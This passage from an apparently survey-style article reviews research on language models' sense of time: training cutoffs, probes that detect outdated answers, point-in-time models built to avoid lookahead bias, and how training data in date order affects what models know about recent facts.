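For a model fine-tuned with such system prompts, the declared year was correct for 94.6% of the 351 target years from 1900 to 2250. The implied year was correct for 1.7% of them and always fell between 2019 and 2030. Shifted fine-tuning moved the implied year only when the target was at most a few decades ahead, and the implied year matched the target exactly in one of eight models. Only the edit aimed at verb tenses moved the implied year reliably. It brought the implied year within six years of every target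 but left the declared year at 2022 or 2023.

The problem persisted in larger and newer models. With the year in the system prompt, Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters always declared it correctly, but their implied year matched it in only 0.6%, 1.1% and 53.3% of cases, respectively.

The two years seem to depend on different parts of the model. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the researchers found a single direction in the activations at the last token of the year that carries information about tense. Swapping its value between prompts with a past and a future year changed the tense that the model predicted. They found no single location for the declared year. The layers and tokens that mattered varied with the wording of the question, and the first token often mattered most even when it had nothing to do with time. Changing one mechanism would therefore probably not change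 the other. The link between years and tenses also appears throughout the pretraining text, and a short later stage of training supplies only a little evidence against it.

The experiments do not show how much the implied year matters to users. Using the wrong tense is a minor error compared with giving the wrong name, and the researchers did not test whether changing the implied year changes the facts a model gives.

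Developers mostly rely on putting the current date in the system prompt, as with Meta's Llama 3. This lets a model give the correct date when asked, and the prompting results on TAQA suggest that it can also help the model recall newer facts. It cannot supply facts from after training, so many products add web search. Without a date, a model may insist on an old one. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite a November 2025 post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who reported that a model "refused to believe me that it is 2025".

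Fine-tuning for chat may also weaken the link between events and dates. In *Time Awareness in Large Language Models* (2024), Herel, Mikolov and colleagues put different dates before news headlines and checked which year made each headline most probable. The base version of Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 picked the right year for 55% of headlines, and the chat version for 44%.

### Predicting which answers are out of date

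If software could tell which answers were probably outdated, it could look up only those. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) looked for a signal that an answer is outdated in six chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024. They used dated Wikidata records to write 3,511 questions about heads of government, head coaches, chairs of organisations and company owners. They call a fact "drifted" for a model if the right answer at the model's cutoff differs from the one in April 2026, when they took their copy of Wikidata.

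They sorted answers into five categories and illustrated them with the example of a football coach. A coached the team until 2020, B coached it from 2020 to 2023, C has coached it since, and D never has. Someone asks in 2026 who the coach is.

| Model's answer | Cutoff in 2024, no change since | Cutoff in 2022, coach has changed since |
|---|---|---|
| A | Anachronism | Stale recall |
| B | Anachronism | Obsolete-current |
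| C | Stable-correct | Correct, outside the five categories |
| D | Wrong, outside the five categories | Confabulation |

An "obsolete-current" answer was right when training ended, and is the error people expect from an old model. A "stale recall" was already out of date at the cutoff. An "anachronism" was also out of date at the cutoff, but the model's cutoff came after the latest change, so its training text may well have included the right person's name.

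For Llama 2, the researchers counted 165 obsolete-current answers, 190 stale recalls and 864 confabulations. Most of its wrong answers about changed facts therefore matched nobody in the records, although gaps in Wikidata or failed name matches may explain some of them. Another 1,611 answers, 46% of the total, were wrong in other ways about facts that had not changed.

The researchers then trained a linear probe on each model's activations at the start of its answer to predict whether the fact had drifted. They tested the probe on facts it had not seen, and used only questions about years after the cutoff, because otherwise the year in the question gives away much of the answer. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen drifted fact above one that has not drifted. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The probe scored 0.80 to 0.93, depending on the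 model. Methods that measure a model's confidence, its consistency or signs of a false statement averaged 0.49 to 0.56. Confidence is a poor guide because models are often confident in outdated answers, and about 31% of stale recalls were more confident than a typical correct answer.

A model cannot contain news of a change that happened after its training, so the probe must be using signs that a change is likely. Some posts change hands often, and a simple formula with no access to the model can use that:

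s = 1 − e^(−ρΔ)

Here ρ is the number of changes per year before the cutoff and Δ is the number of years since. For a team that changes coach every three years, s is 1 − e^(−2/3), or about 0.49, two years after the cutoff. On facts that had changed at least once before the cutoff, this formula scored 0.71 and the probe scored 0.91, so the probe was using more than the rate of change.

Elbadry and colleagues also asked pairs of models the same questions about posts whose holder had changed between the two models' cutoffs. The model with the earlier cutoff got the higher drift score in at least 97.5% of comparisons, which they take as evidence that the signal is specific to each model. But each model had its own probe, trained with labels based on that model's cutoff, so the probes could account for part of the difference.

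In a simulation that allowed lookups for 20% of questions, the probe caught 63% of the outdated answers. The formula caught 49%, a measure of the model's uncertainty 45%, and a probe trained to detect wrong answers 29%. The simulated lookups always returned the right answer, unlike real searches. The probe did worse on kinds of facts missing from its training, with an average AUROC of 0.82 when each of 18 kinds was left out in turn. It isn't needed for questions that plainly ask about today's news, but it could help software that answers many routine questions and can't search for every one.

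### Stated cutoffs in late 2026

Developers have shortened the time between the end of a model's training text and its release. Anthropic lists June 2026 as the end of the training text for its four current models, Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives 30 April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra, which preceded GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025 for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and July 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

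Anthropic publishes two dates for each model, a "reliable knowledge cutoff" and a "training data cutoff", which resemble the effective and stated cutoffs. The two can be the same, as on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page, which gives June 2026 for both. The model came out on 1 September. If the reliable date is accurate, this model lags much less than the open models that Cheng and colleagues measured, but those were far smaller and older, so their results can't show whether the date is accurate.

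Recent training data also ages while a model stays in use. Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026 with both cutoff dates in January 2026, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page says the company will not retire it before 9 June 2027. By then its newest training text will be more than 16 months old.

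## 2024–2026: Models trained only on text before a chosen date

Chatbot developers usually want the latest possible training cutoff, but some economists and historians want an early one and need to know its exact date. An economist might give a model the financial news of summer 2008 and ask where share prices are heading. If the model predicts the autumn's crash, it may have inferred this from the news, or its training data may have included reports of the crash. Economists call this problem lookahead bias. It spoils any test of forecasting on past events, because nobody can tell the two cases apart.

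Telling a model to answer as if it were 2008 doesn't remove what it learned about later years from its weights. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a paper on a model of classical Chinese, cites an argument by Underwood and colleagues that neither prompting nor fine-tuning removes anachronism. Some researchers therefore build point-in-time models, which are trained only on text that existed before a chosen date. Comparing models trained the same way but with different cutoffs can also show how the training date affects a model.

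### Four families with yearly cutoffs

According to Kocur's *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), Drinkall and colleagues trained the twelve small TiMaGPT models from scratch in 2024, one for each cutoff year. *DatedGPT* did the same with larger models. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) instead trained ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT on text from before 2000, then on the text of each later year in turn, and saved a copy of each model, called a checkpoint, for every year. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Schwab and colleagues, 2026) also saved yearly checkpoints of its models, called PIT, but trained them on a much longer stream of web text.

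The last column of the table compares each family's 2024 model with a model trained without a date limit. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most plausible of four endings to a short passage, so guessing scores 25%. A GLUE score is the average of eight tests of language understanding. TiMaGPT has dashes because Kocur's description of it reports no leak test or scores.

| Family | Cutoffs | Parameters | Training text | Source of dates | Check for leaks | Score against an unrestricted model |
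|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiMaGPT | 2011–2022 | As GPT-2 small | Wikipedia and news | Page revisions and publication dates | – | – |
| ChronoBERT | 1999–2024 | 149 million | 7 billion tokens from before 2000, used repeatedly, then 65 billion newer ones | Publication dates | Later presidents and events | GLUE: 85.5, against 88 for ModernBERT |
| ChronoGPT | 1999–2024 | 1.55 billion | The same | Publication dates | Later presidents and events | HellaSwag: 43.9, against 62.0 for Gemma 3 1B |
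| DatedGPT | 2013–2024 | 1.3 billion | About 100 billion tokens per model | Crawl dates | Perplexity on company news | HellaSwag: 53.2, against 62.0 for Gemma 3 1B |
| PIT | 2013–2024 | 1.5 and 4 billion | 170 billion and 1 trillion tokens | Timestamps in FineWeb, a web corpus | Filter on fine-tuning examples only | HellaSwag, larger model: 72.2, against 76.0 for Gemma 3 4B |

Kelly and colleagues conclude that researchers must give up "very little" performance to avoid lookahead bias. Their HellaSwag results support this, but that is one of the tests on which their models did better. Averaged over seven tests, the larger PIT model scored 58.1, against 69.2 for Gemma 3 4B and 66.1 for LLaMA-7B. Gemma 3 1B, with about a quarter of the parameters, scored 58.5. The gap between PIT and Gemma 3 4B was widest on easy school science questions, at 54.4 against 81.8.

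These gaps are weak evidence about the effect of the date limit. The PIT model in the comparison was trained on web text up to December 2024, while LLaMA-7B came out in early 2023, so the limit cannot have excluded anything LLaMA-7B learned from. The difference must come from the mix of text, the training recipe or the chronological order of the training data. Kelly and colleagues attribute it mostly to scale.

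After fine-tuning, DatedGPT's 2024 model averaged 41.8 over seven tests, slightly above the 41.1 of SmolLM-1.7B, a model of similar size with no date limit on its training text. That lead comes entirely from the test of following formatting instructions, on which DatedGPT scored 35.3 and SmolLM 15.5. On the other six tests, SmolLM averaged 45.4 and DatedGPT 42.9.

### What a crawl date guarantees

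For avoiding lookahead bias, the crawl date is the safest of the three dates a web page can have. A page that a crawler fetched in 2015 cannot contain news from 2016. Its text may be much older, but old text does not harm a forecasting test.

A document's recorded writing date doesn't guarantee that all its text is that old. An article from 2005 that an editor updated in 2019 still carries its original date on many sites, so a filter that trusts this date lets text from 2019 into the training data of a model with a 2005 cutoff. TiMaGPT avoids the problem for Wikipedia by reconstructing each page as it stood before the cutoff. For scanned documents, He et al. warn that the digitising software may have recorded the wrong date.

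Kelly and colleagues describe FineWeb's timestamps as publication dates, while the DatedGPT team, which used an educational subset of the same corpus, describes them as crawl dates. Crawl dates are better for avoiding lookahead bias but worse for studying how language changes, because a model labelled 2013 was trained on text from many earlier years.

Fine-tuning can also introduce knowledge from after the cutoff date. Most collections of sample questions and answers come from people or models working today, so fine-tuning a 2013 model on them may teach it about 2023. For DatedGPT, a current model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wrote about 60,000 new examples for each year by turning web pages from that year into questions and answers. It could use only words from the page and a fixed list of words such as pronouns and conjunctions, and a script discarded any example that broke this rule.

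Kelly and colleagues instead filtered existing examples. They asked GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, to remove those containing facts that could become outdated, and kept about 89% of them. This filter is wrong for the purpose because it keeps permanent facts that were not yet known at the chosen date. For example, the instructions to GPT-5 nano list a statement about a feature of React 18 as safe to keep because the fact will not change. But React 18, a programming library, came out in 2022, so nobody could have known that fact in 2013.

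### Looking for leaks in finished models

He and colleagues tested whether their models knew about events after the training cutoffs. Each of the 26 yearly checkpoints had to name the president inaugurated in 1993, 2001, 2009, 2017, 2021 and 2025. In a second test, the models had to supply a key word missing from sentences about the Enron scandal, the SARS outbreak, the subprime crisis, the Brexit referendum, the coronavirus pandemic and the release of ChatGPT.

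| Test | Model | Right answers, up to the cutoff | Right answers, after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidents | ChronoBERT | 68 of 78 | 1 of 78 |
| Presidents | ChronoGPT | 77 of 78 | 4 of 78 |
| Events | ChronoBERT | 72 of 80 | 0 of 76 |
| Events | ChronoGPT | 74 of 80 | 0 of 76 |

All five correct answers about years after the cutoff named Donald Trump for 2025. They came from checkpoints dated 2017 to 2020, whose training text covered his first term, so the models were probably repeating his name rather than predicting his return to office.

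He and colleagues conclude that the training text shows no evidence of leakage. The test would catch a large leak, but a weak model can pass it by knowing little. The 1999 ChronoBERT filled in "Roosevelt" as the president for 1993, six years before its cutoff. Since it couldn't name Bill Clinton, its failure to name Barack Obama doesn't show that its training text was clean. The questions also concern some of the most famous events of the period, so they would miss a few stray pages about a single company, which could still affect a test on that company's shares.

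DatedGPT used Cheng and colleagues' perplexity method for estimating effective cutoffs, measuring each model's perplexity on news headlines about listed companies for every quarter from 2013 to 2024. For the 2020 model, perplexity turned upwards around 2020 and then rose steadily. As in Lazaridou and colleagues' comparison, such a rise needs a control, which the other models in the family provide. The turning point moves with the cutoff, and differences in difficulty between the headlines could not explain that. The measure shows where most of a model's text ends, but it is much less sensitive to a small amount of later text.

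### How much knowing the future helps

Model families with many cutoffs also let researchers measure lookahead bias. The DatedGPT paper had models classify 61,290 headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good, bad or neutral news for the company's share price, then measured how strongly the answers predicted the next day's return. The model with the previous year's cutoff judged each headline in the test without lookahead bias, while the 2024 model judged them all in the test with it.

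The fine-tuned DatedGPT predicted the next day's return better with lookahead bias, meaning that its training data included text from after the prediction date. A one-standard-deviation change in its answers was associated with a difference of 0.283% in the next day's return without lookahead bias and 0.330% with it. For the larger PIT model, the figures were 0.296% and 0.327%. The figures with lookahead bias are therefore about 17% higher for DatedGPT and 10% higher for the PIT model.

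The team also reports a "lookahead premium" of 0.264%, which sounds much larger. It comes from this equation, in which s_f is the earlier model's answer, s_b is the 2024 model's answer, and the omitted terms account for the company and the date:

return = β₁ s_f + β₂ (s_b − s_f) + …

The premium is β₂ times the standard deviation of the difference between the two answers. The right-hand side can be rewritten as (β₁ − β₂) s_f + β₂ s_b, so β₂ is the weight on the 2024 model's answer when the earlier model's answer is also available. Combining two models' imperfect readings of a headline usually predicts better than using one, even if neither model was trained on text written after the headline. Some of the premium probably comes from this effect, and replacing the 2024 model with a second model that has an equally early cutoff would show how much.

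Other results also suggest a modest bias in this task. In a test by He and colleagues, portfolios built from news between 2008 and 2023 had a Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, of 4.80 with ChronoBERT, using only checkpoints trained on text from before each year's news. Llama 3.1, which is over 50 times larger and had training text from the whole period, reached 4.90, and the difference was not significant. In Kelly and colleagues' test, the fine-tuned PIT checkpoints outperformed the final model, which was trained on all the text.

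Tests that ask a model to predict next-day share prices may be distorted less than most by what the model remembers from training, because few people write about how one company's shares moved on an ordinary day. The distortion would probably be far greater in a test that asked for the winner of an election.

### talkie, a model from 1930

Some researchers have moved the cutoff back by a century. Historians can use these models, which also allow experiments that are impossible with a model trained on the web. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

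The largest such model described in April 2026 was talkie (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, *Introducing talkie*, 2026). It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The team chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because works up to then are out of copyright in the United States.

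They measured how surprising later history is to the model, as loss in bits per byte of text, using nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". Surprise rose for events after the cutoff, most sharply for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Earlier studies of drift covered gaps of a few years to about a decade, over which loss kept rising. Over 80 years it seems to reach a ceiling, perhaps because events of 1970 and 2010 are about equally surprising to a model whose training text predates computers and space flight.

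The team also trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture and the same amount of computation, but on FineWeb. The twin did better overall on standard tests, though the two were similar on basic language understanding and numeracy, and talkie was behind on knowledge. Removing questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

Levine and colleagues suspect the rest comes from the subjects covered and from poor scans. All of talkie's text was originally on paper, and the software that reads scanned pages makes many mistakes. In a controlled experiment, models trained on text from conventional scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer AI systems read old pages more accurately, but the team found that they sometimes insert modern facts, which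 would undermine the date cutoff.

Because talkie's training text predates digital computers, researchers can also use the model to test how far generalisation extends beyond the training text. Given a few Python programs as examples, it solved some programming problems, but only with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one case, given a function that shifts letters forward by five places, it wrote the reverse function by changing a plus sign to a minus.

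### Later text in old books

Talkie's training data included some text written after its cutoff date. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters clearly contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and the 13-billion-parameter model contains some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The team had filtered out documents containing anachronistic phrases, but the filter missed some later text. They think the likely sources are modern documents catalogued with the wrong date and old books with an introduction or footnotes added by a later editor.

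*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes another way later text can leak into the training data. Its filter used the main date in each source's record, which for a long-running periodical could be the year it started, so volumes from after 1913 passed. The paper adds that some leaks, such as later social values, are hard to test for.

Fine-tuning raises the same problem as it does for models with more recent cutoffs. The talkie team took its first examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias of the period, but then used Claude models to judge talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it. One early version ended up answering in lists, as chatbots do.

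Kocur gives the most detailed account of cleaning an old corpus. The corpus holds about 3.1 billion words of Polish printed from 1800 to 1918, mostly periodicals, and Kocur trained models of 47 to 349 million parameters on it. To find later text, Kocur searched for words such as "Hitler", for copyright notices and for years after 1918, and removed about 3,300 suspect documents. A separate search removed 418 near-duplicates.

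Many apparent anachronisms turned out to be in genuine period texts. A loan contract from 1908 ran until 1968, and "1989" in an old encyclopedia was a misread "1289". Some real leaks were harder to spot, such as a Polish translation of Proust from the late 1930s that a library catalogue had filed under the period of the original work. The finished 349-million-parameter model's loss was about 3.1 bits per byte higher on words from after 1918 than on words of the period. Two modern Polish models did not show this gap.

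### Separating the date from the text

Limiting training text to what was written before a chosen date also changes how much text there is, where it comes from and how clean it is. Each model family handles this differently.

He and colleagues had only 7 billion tokens from before 2000, and their 1999 ChronoGPT went through them about ten times. It scored 77.4 on GLUE, against 81.6 for the 2024 version, which also trained on 65 billion newer tokens. The later model had far more varied text, so the gain cannot be attributed to recency. Both models' loss on test text fell sharply from 2013, when the researchers added web crawls to the training mix. But the test text also came from web crawls, so part of the fall may only mean that the training and test text had become more alike.

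Earlier PIT checkpoints have had less training than later ones, since a 2014 checkpoint has seen only the beginning of the stream. The learning rate stays high for the first half of the run and then shrinks towards the end, which usually lowers the loss. Early checkpoints miss this final stage, so they may look worse than a model that finished training with the same cutoff.

DatedGPT offers the cleanest comparison, because every model has the same design and about the same number of training tokens. The average score after fine-tuning rose only from 39.4 for the 2013 model to 41.8 for the 2024 one. Before fine-tuning, HellaSwag scores rose from 48.8 to 54.6 when the models were given five examples first. The largest one-year rise, from 49.3 to 51.3, came between the 2016 and 2017 models, and Common Crawl widened its coverage in 2017. That may be a coincidence, but a change in which sites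 the crawler visited could affect a model as much as a change in the world.

DatedGPT's models scored between 23% and 27% on MMLU, a four-choice test of school and professional knowledge. This is about the same as guessing, so they cannot show how knowledge of particular facts changes with the cutoff. Historical models are also harder to evaluate because a test's wording can matter as much as its content, so a score on a modern test partly measures how modern a model's English is. In *A Language Model from 1913*, removing questions about later topics barely changed the score of GPT-2 XL, a modern model (48.8 to 48.2), but rewriting the questions to address the mismatch in language style lowered it to 41.2.

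## 2025–2026: Training on text in date order

Kelly and colleagues trained their PIT models on web text from oldest to newest so that a single run would produce a model for every year. Other researchers have also kept periods apart in training, but to help a model give the answer that fits the year in the question.

### Separate experts for separate periods

For *TiMoE*, researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, divided 100 billion tokens of educational web text into six two-year periods, from 2013–2014 to 2023–2024, and trained a separate GPT-2 model of 480 million parameters on each. They call these models experts. When a question comes with a date, the system ignores every expert that trained on later text and combines the predictions of the others:

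P(next token) = Σₖ wₖ Pₖ(next token)

Here Pₖ is the probability from the expert for period k, and the weights wₖ add up to 1. The weights can be equal, or a small added network can set them based on the text. In one version, the researchers also trained the experts a little further alongside this network, using each document to update only the expert for its period.

Later training can't overwrite a finished expert, so adding a new period causes no forgetting. But mixing the experts can again average answers from different periods. Suppose an agency changed heads at the start of 2019 and each expert gives the right name for its own period with certainty. For a question about 2024, an equal mix of all six experts gives the old and new heads a probability of 0.5 each. The added network can weight the experts unequally, but it has to infer the relevant period from the question's wording.

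The team tested the system on TSQA, 10,063 multiple-choice questions that they compiled from earlier datasets. Each question has one answer that is right for the given year and three wrong ones, labelled as past, future or irrelevant. The versions with learned weights scored about 3% higher than the 3-billion-parameter Falcon 3, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 models. The team stresses how small each expert is, but the six together have about 2.9 billion parameters, roughly as many as each of those models.

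The source of the gain is unclear. Ignoring later experts can only prevent answers from the future, yet the largest reductions were in answers from the past and irrelevant answers. On eight general tests, the best versions averaged 49.6%, against 52.5% for a single GPT-2 model trained on all 100 billion tokens. The lower score is expected, since no expert had more than 25 billion tokens. The newest had under 10 billion, and some of that text was much older than its label because the team sorted pages by crawl date.

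### One model, two orders

In May 2026, Fabre and colleagues at the Paris laboratory Kyutai reported two training runs of the same 6-billion-parameter transformer, each on 2.5 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text in 24 European languages. One run shuffled dumps from 2020 to 2024 together, and the other took dumps from 2018 to 2025 in date order, at about 315 billion tokens a year.

Both runs used a high, constant learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. To get a finished model, the researchers branched off from the main run and lowered the learning rate to a tenth of that value over 30,000 steps, a stage called the cool-down. They did this at the end of each year of text, producing eight date-ordered checkpoints, and at matching points in the shuffled run. Each cool-down uses about 126 billion tokens, which is 5% of the whole run but 40% of one year's text. For a date-ordered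 checkpoint, all of these tokens normally come from the newest year.

To test the models, the team built KairosQA from Wikidata. They selected facts whose answers had changed at least twice between 2018 and 2025, then kept only the 20% of subjects with the most Wikipedia page views. After checks by Claude and by hand, 7,167 items remained, such as the head coach of the Charlotte Hornets. GPT-4o mini wrote a question for each item with a slot for the year, so the same question can be used for 2019 or 2024.

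The researchers scored the answers in two ways. In the cloze version, they measured the probability that the model gave to each of four possible answers, adjusted for length so that long names were not at a disadvantage, and counted the item as correct if the right answer ranked first. The wrong options came mostly from neighbouring years, so a model has to link the name to the year and not only to the team. Guessing scores about 25%. In the free-answer version, the model wrote its own answer and the researchers measured its F1.

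### A peak near the cutoff

The shuffled model did best on questions about 2015 and 2020. Its cloze accuracy fell steeply for later years, to near chance for 2024, although its training text included dumps from that year. Shuffled checkpoints trained on 0.9 trillion and 2.5 trillion tokens had almost the same pattern of accuracy by year, as the averaging formula predicts when extra text has the same mix of dates.

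Each date-ordered checkpoint scored highest on the year before its training text ended, and its scores declined for later years. The final checkpoint scored 38.6% on 2024 and 38.3% on 2025.

Fabre and colleagues suggest that the shuffled model lags because pages repeat across dumps. A page from 2020 that stays online can appear in the dumps of all five years, while a page from 2024 can appear only in the last. Training in date order also repeats the old page, but each year's text adds new pages, and the model sees no earlier dumps after them.

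Scores for the open models in the comparison, from the Llama, Gemma, Olmo and Qwen families, declined in the same way as the shuffled model's. The larger open models scored higher overall, but from 2023 on the date-ordered model beat some that were much larger than it. Llama 3.1's training text ends in December 2023, so a low score on 2024 is expected. The decline before each model's cutoff is better evidence of a lag.

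A score of 38.6% is still low. The date-ordered model chose correctly between two options about 58% of the time. Its free-form answers for 2024 had an F1 of about 0.40 for the most popular tenth of subjects and 0.10 to 0.15 for the less popular half. So the model had learned recent facts mainly about people and teams that many pages mention.

Training in date order didn't lower general ability. Kyutai's *Sequential Helium 6B*, the page for the released models, reports that the date-ordered and shuffled models both averaged 77.0 on OLMES, a group of ten English tests of knowledge and common sense. The date-ordered model scored higher on MMLU (59.2 against 56.9), and the shuffled model scored higher on HellaSwag (81.2 against 78.9).

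The shuffled model had led for the first half of training, though, and the date-ordered model caught up only in the last third. The researchers suspected that older dumps contain worse text, so they took the date-ordered model as it stood at the end of the 2021 text and ran its cooldown on text from 2024 instead of 2021. This raised its OLMES score from 71.7 to 73.2. Part of the early deficit therefore seems to come from the text rather than the order.

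### Forgetting, and two failed repairs

The drawback of training in date order is that the model forgets earlier years. The final checkpoint did better on recent years than on older ones, whereas earlier checkpoints had done best on those older years. The researchers first tried to fix this by averaging the weights of the yearly checkpoints. The table gives cloze accuracy by the year in the question.

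| Model | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final date-ordered checkpoint | 34.1 | 32.4 | 35.2 | 38.6 | 38.3 |
| Average, equal weights | 29.7 | 26.9 | 25.2 | 24.6 | 23.7 |
| Average, weight doubling each year | 32.3 | 31.7 | 33.8 | 33.5 | 29.6 |

Both checkpoint averages did worse than the final checkpoint in every year, including the older years they should have helped. The equally weighted average fell to chance for 2024 and 2025. Nylund and colleagues had successfully mixed the weights of models trained on different years, but those models shared a starting point and a short fine-tuning had changed each one only slightly. Kyutai's checkpoints are hundreds of billions of training tokens apart, which may be why averaging them produces a poor model.

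The other attempt was replay. In the last 30,000 steps, half of the text came from 2025 and half from 2020, filtered for educational content. Cloze accuracy on older facts rose slightly, free answers didn't improve, and accuracy on facts from 2021 to 2025 fell. Changing the proportions raised accuracy for one period but lowered it for the other. Replay had removed nearly all forgetting in the TiC-LM experiments, but Li and colleagues mixed in old text throughout training and measured forgetting by perplexity, which a changed name barely affects.

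### What else differed between the runs

Fabre and colleagues conclude that shuffling is a primary cause of the lag. Their evidence is suggestive, but the two runs differed in more than data order.

The shuffled run's text ended in 2024 and the date-ordered run's in 2025. People keep writing about a year after it ends, so a dump from 2025 is a good source on 2024, and only the date-ordered model had it. The researchers acknowledge the mismatch and argue that the extra text from 2018 and 2019 was too poor to be an advantage. That answers the objection about the early years but not the one about 2025. A fairer comparison is between the shuffled model and the date-ordered checkpoint for 2024, whose text also ends that year. If the shuffled run divided its text evenly, it had about 500 billion tokens for each year, against 315 billion in the date-ordered run, yet it still did worse on recent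 facts.

The questions also favour facts that change fast. Of those for 2024, 38% ask which team someone plays for, 22% who won an award, 15% who coaches a team and only 13% who held a position, such as a public office. Averaging does the most harm when answers change often, so the lag is probably smaller for facts that last a decade. The finding rests on one benchmark, because the models scored too low on the older TAQA questions (an F1 of 1.5 to 10%) for the researchers to draw a strong conclusion.

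KairosQA also can't fully distinguish a model that has learned when facts were true from one that favors the newest name. Every question states a year, but a model that ignores the year and gives the latest name it has learned will do well on questions about 2024. Asking about the same team in two different years, and counting only items where both answers are right, would tell the two apart. The distinction matters because a later experiment found that date-ordered training teaches a model to give the year little weight.

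### The same objective, a different lesson

In *Specialists Learn Faster*, published in October 2026, Zhao and Zhu explain how order can matter when the text is identical. Training tries to minimise the average loss over all records. Reordering the records doesn't change that average for any setting of the weights, so shuffled and date-ordered training have the same objective. But the training algorithm adjusts the weights batch by batch, so each update is based on the loss for the current stretch of text, not the whole corpus.

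A stretch of training text in date order mostly repeats one answer to a question, while a shuffled stretch mixes old and new answers, so the model needs the year to tell them apart.

Zhao and Zhu measured this on their imaginary biographies, in which each person appears 1,000 times and changes employer about ten times. In date order, 99% of consecutive records about the same person gave the same details, compared with about 20% after shuffling. Knowing the year could lower the loss by at most 0.01 bits per record in a date-ordered stretch and 0.69 bits in a shuffled one.

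They also tested how the finished models use the year in a question. For 115 questions about past years, they copied in activations from the same question about 2024, one location at a time, to see which copies moved the answer towards the 2024 one. In the shuffled model, the year strongly affected the answer from the first attention layer, while in the date-ordered model the effect built up slowly through the layers and stayed weak.

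A date-ordered model might keep some trace of when it learned a fact. *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that a linear probe can read the order in which a fine-tuned model learned things, and that this trace survives long further training on shuffled text. It is not known whether the trace also appears in models trained from scratch, and nobody has shown that a model uses it to date a fact.

### Order or ending

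In Kyutai's date-ordered run, the newest text followed seven years of older text and filled the whole cool-down, the last 5% of training. The shuffled run's cool-down had the same mix of years as the rest of its training. The recent peak could therefore come from the long stretch of date-ordered training, from the newest text in the cool-down, or from both.

The training algorithm gives some idea of how much the end should count. Both runs used AdamW, which at each step shrinks all the weights slightly and then adds an update. The final weights are therefore a sum of all the updates, in which older ones have shrunk the most. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, write the share of the update at step i as

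cᵢ = ηᵢ λ × Π (1 − ηⱼ λ), with the product over all later steps j

where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay, which sets how fast the weights shrink. While η is constant, an update's share falls by a factor of e every 1/(ηλ) steps. Kyutai used η = 0.001 and λ = 0.025, which gives 40,000 steps. A year of text took 75,000 steps.

The table shows the resulting shares for the final date-ordered model.

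| Part of training | Share of the steps | Share of the updates in the final weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 to 2023 | 75% | 3% |
| 2024 | 12.5% | 18% |
| 2025, before the cool-down | 7.5% | 45% |
| Cool-down on 2025 text | 5% | 34% |

By this calculation, the last 5% of training has about a third of the influence and the last year of text has nearly four fifths. The order of the text from 2018 to 2022 would hardly matter. But these are shares of the updates, not of the model's knowledge. Later updates build on earlier ones, so the final model still answers some questions about 2018. Bergsma and colleagues also found that the formula alone doesn't predict how well a model retains a piece of text, because early updates lose more of their effect as the other weights change.

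Their experiments show that the best point in training to place a particular kind of text depends on the learning rate. For each learning-rate schedule, they trained ten versions of a 610-million-parameter model, placing the same code-rich text in a different tenth of training each time. When the learning rate dropped sharply after 70% of the steps, text just before the drop helped more than text at the end. *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* likewise finds that a falling learning rate weakens the effect of good text saved for last.

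However, *Straight to Zero* (2025) reports that models overfit the last stretch of training text when the learning rate stays constant or falls only tenfold, but not when it falls to zero. Kyutai's learning rate fell tenfold, so the last text in its training run probably had some extra influence.

Kyutai's own results also show that the text at the end of training matters, since replacing half of the cool-down text was enough to shift accuracy between old and recent years. In the cool-down swap at the end of 2021, one model cooled down on 2024 text. If it had done well on KairosQA questions about 2024, that would have shown that cool-down text alone can teach recent facts, but the researchers report only its general score.

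Zhao and Zhu ran a closer test on a small scale. They took a 110-million-parameter model trained on shuffled biographies, half of them dated, and briefly trained it further on records it had already seen. The old records were dated and shuffled, while the recent ones were undated and either in date order or shuffled. Accuracy on undated questions about a person's latest details rose from 25% to 93% when the recent records were in date order and fell to 22% when they were shuffled. A short stage in date order was therefore enough. Order mattered within that stage because the recent records contained successive answers to the same question.

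These biographies are far tidier than web data, where a dump from 2024 still contains pages from 2015. Some developers already save particular text for the end of pretraining. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes raising the share of curated text during a final stage of 400 billion tokens, and Bergsma and colleagues cite Llama 3 as a model that was trained on extra recent text at the end. Llama 3.1 still lagged by years in several tests, so extra recent text doesn't guarantee recent answers, and it is unknown how much would be enough.

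Two more runs would separate the order from the ending in Kyutai's experiment.

| First 95% of training | Last 5% | In the study? |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | Shuffled | Yes |
| Date order | Newest text | Yes |
| Shuffled | Newest text | No |
| Date order | Shuffled | Only with half 2020 and half 2025 text |

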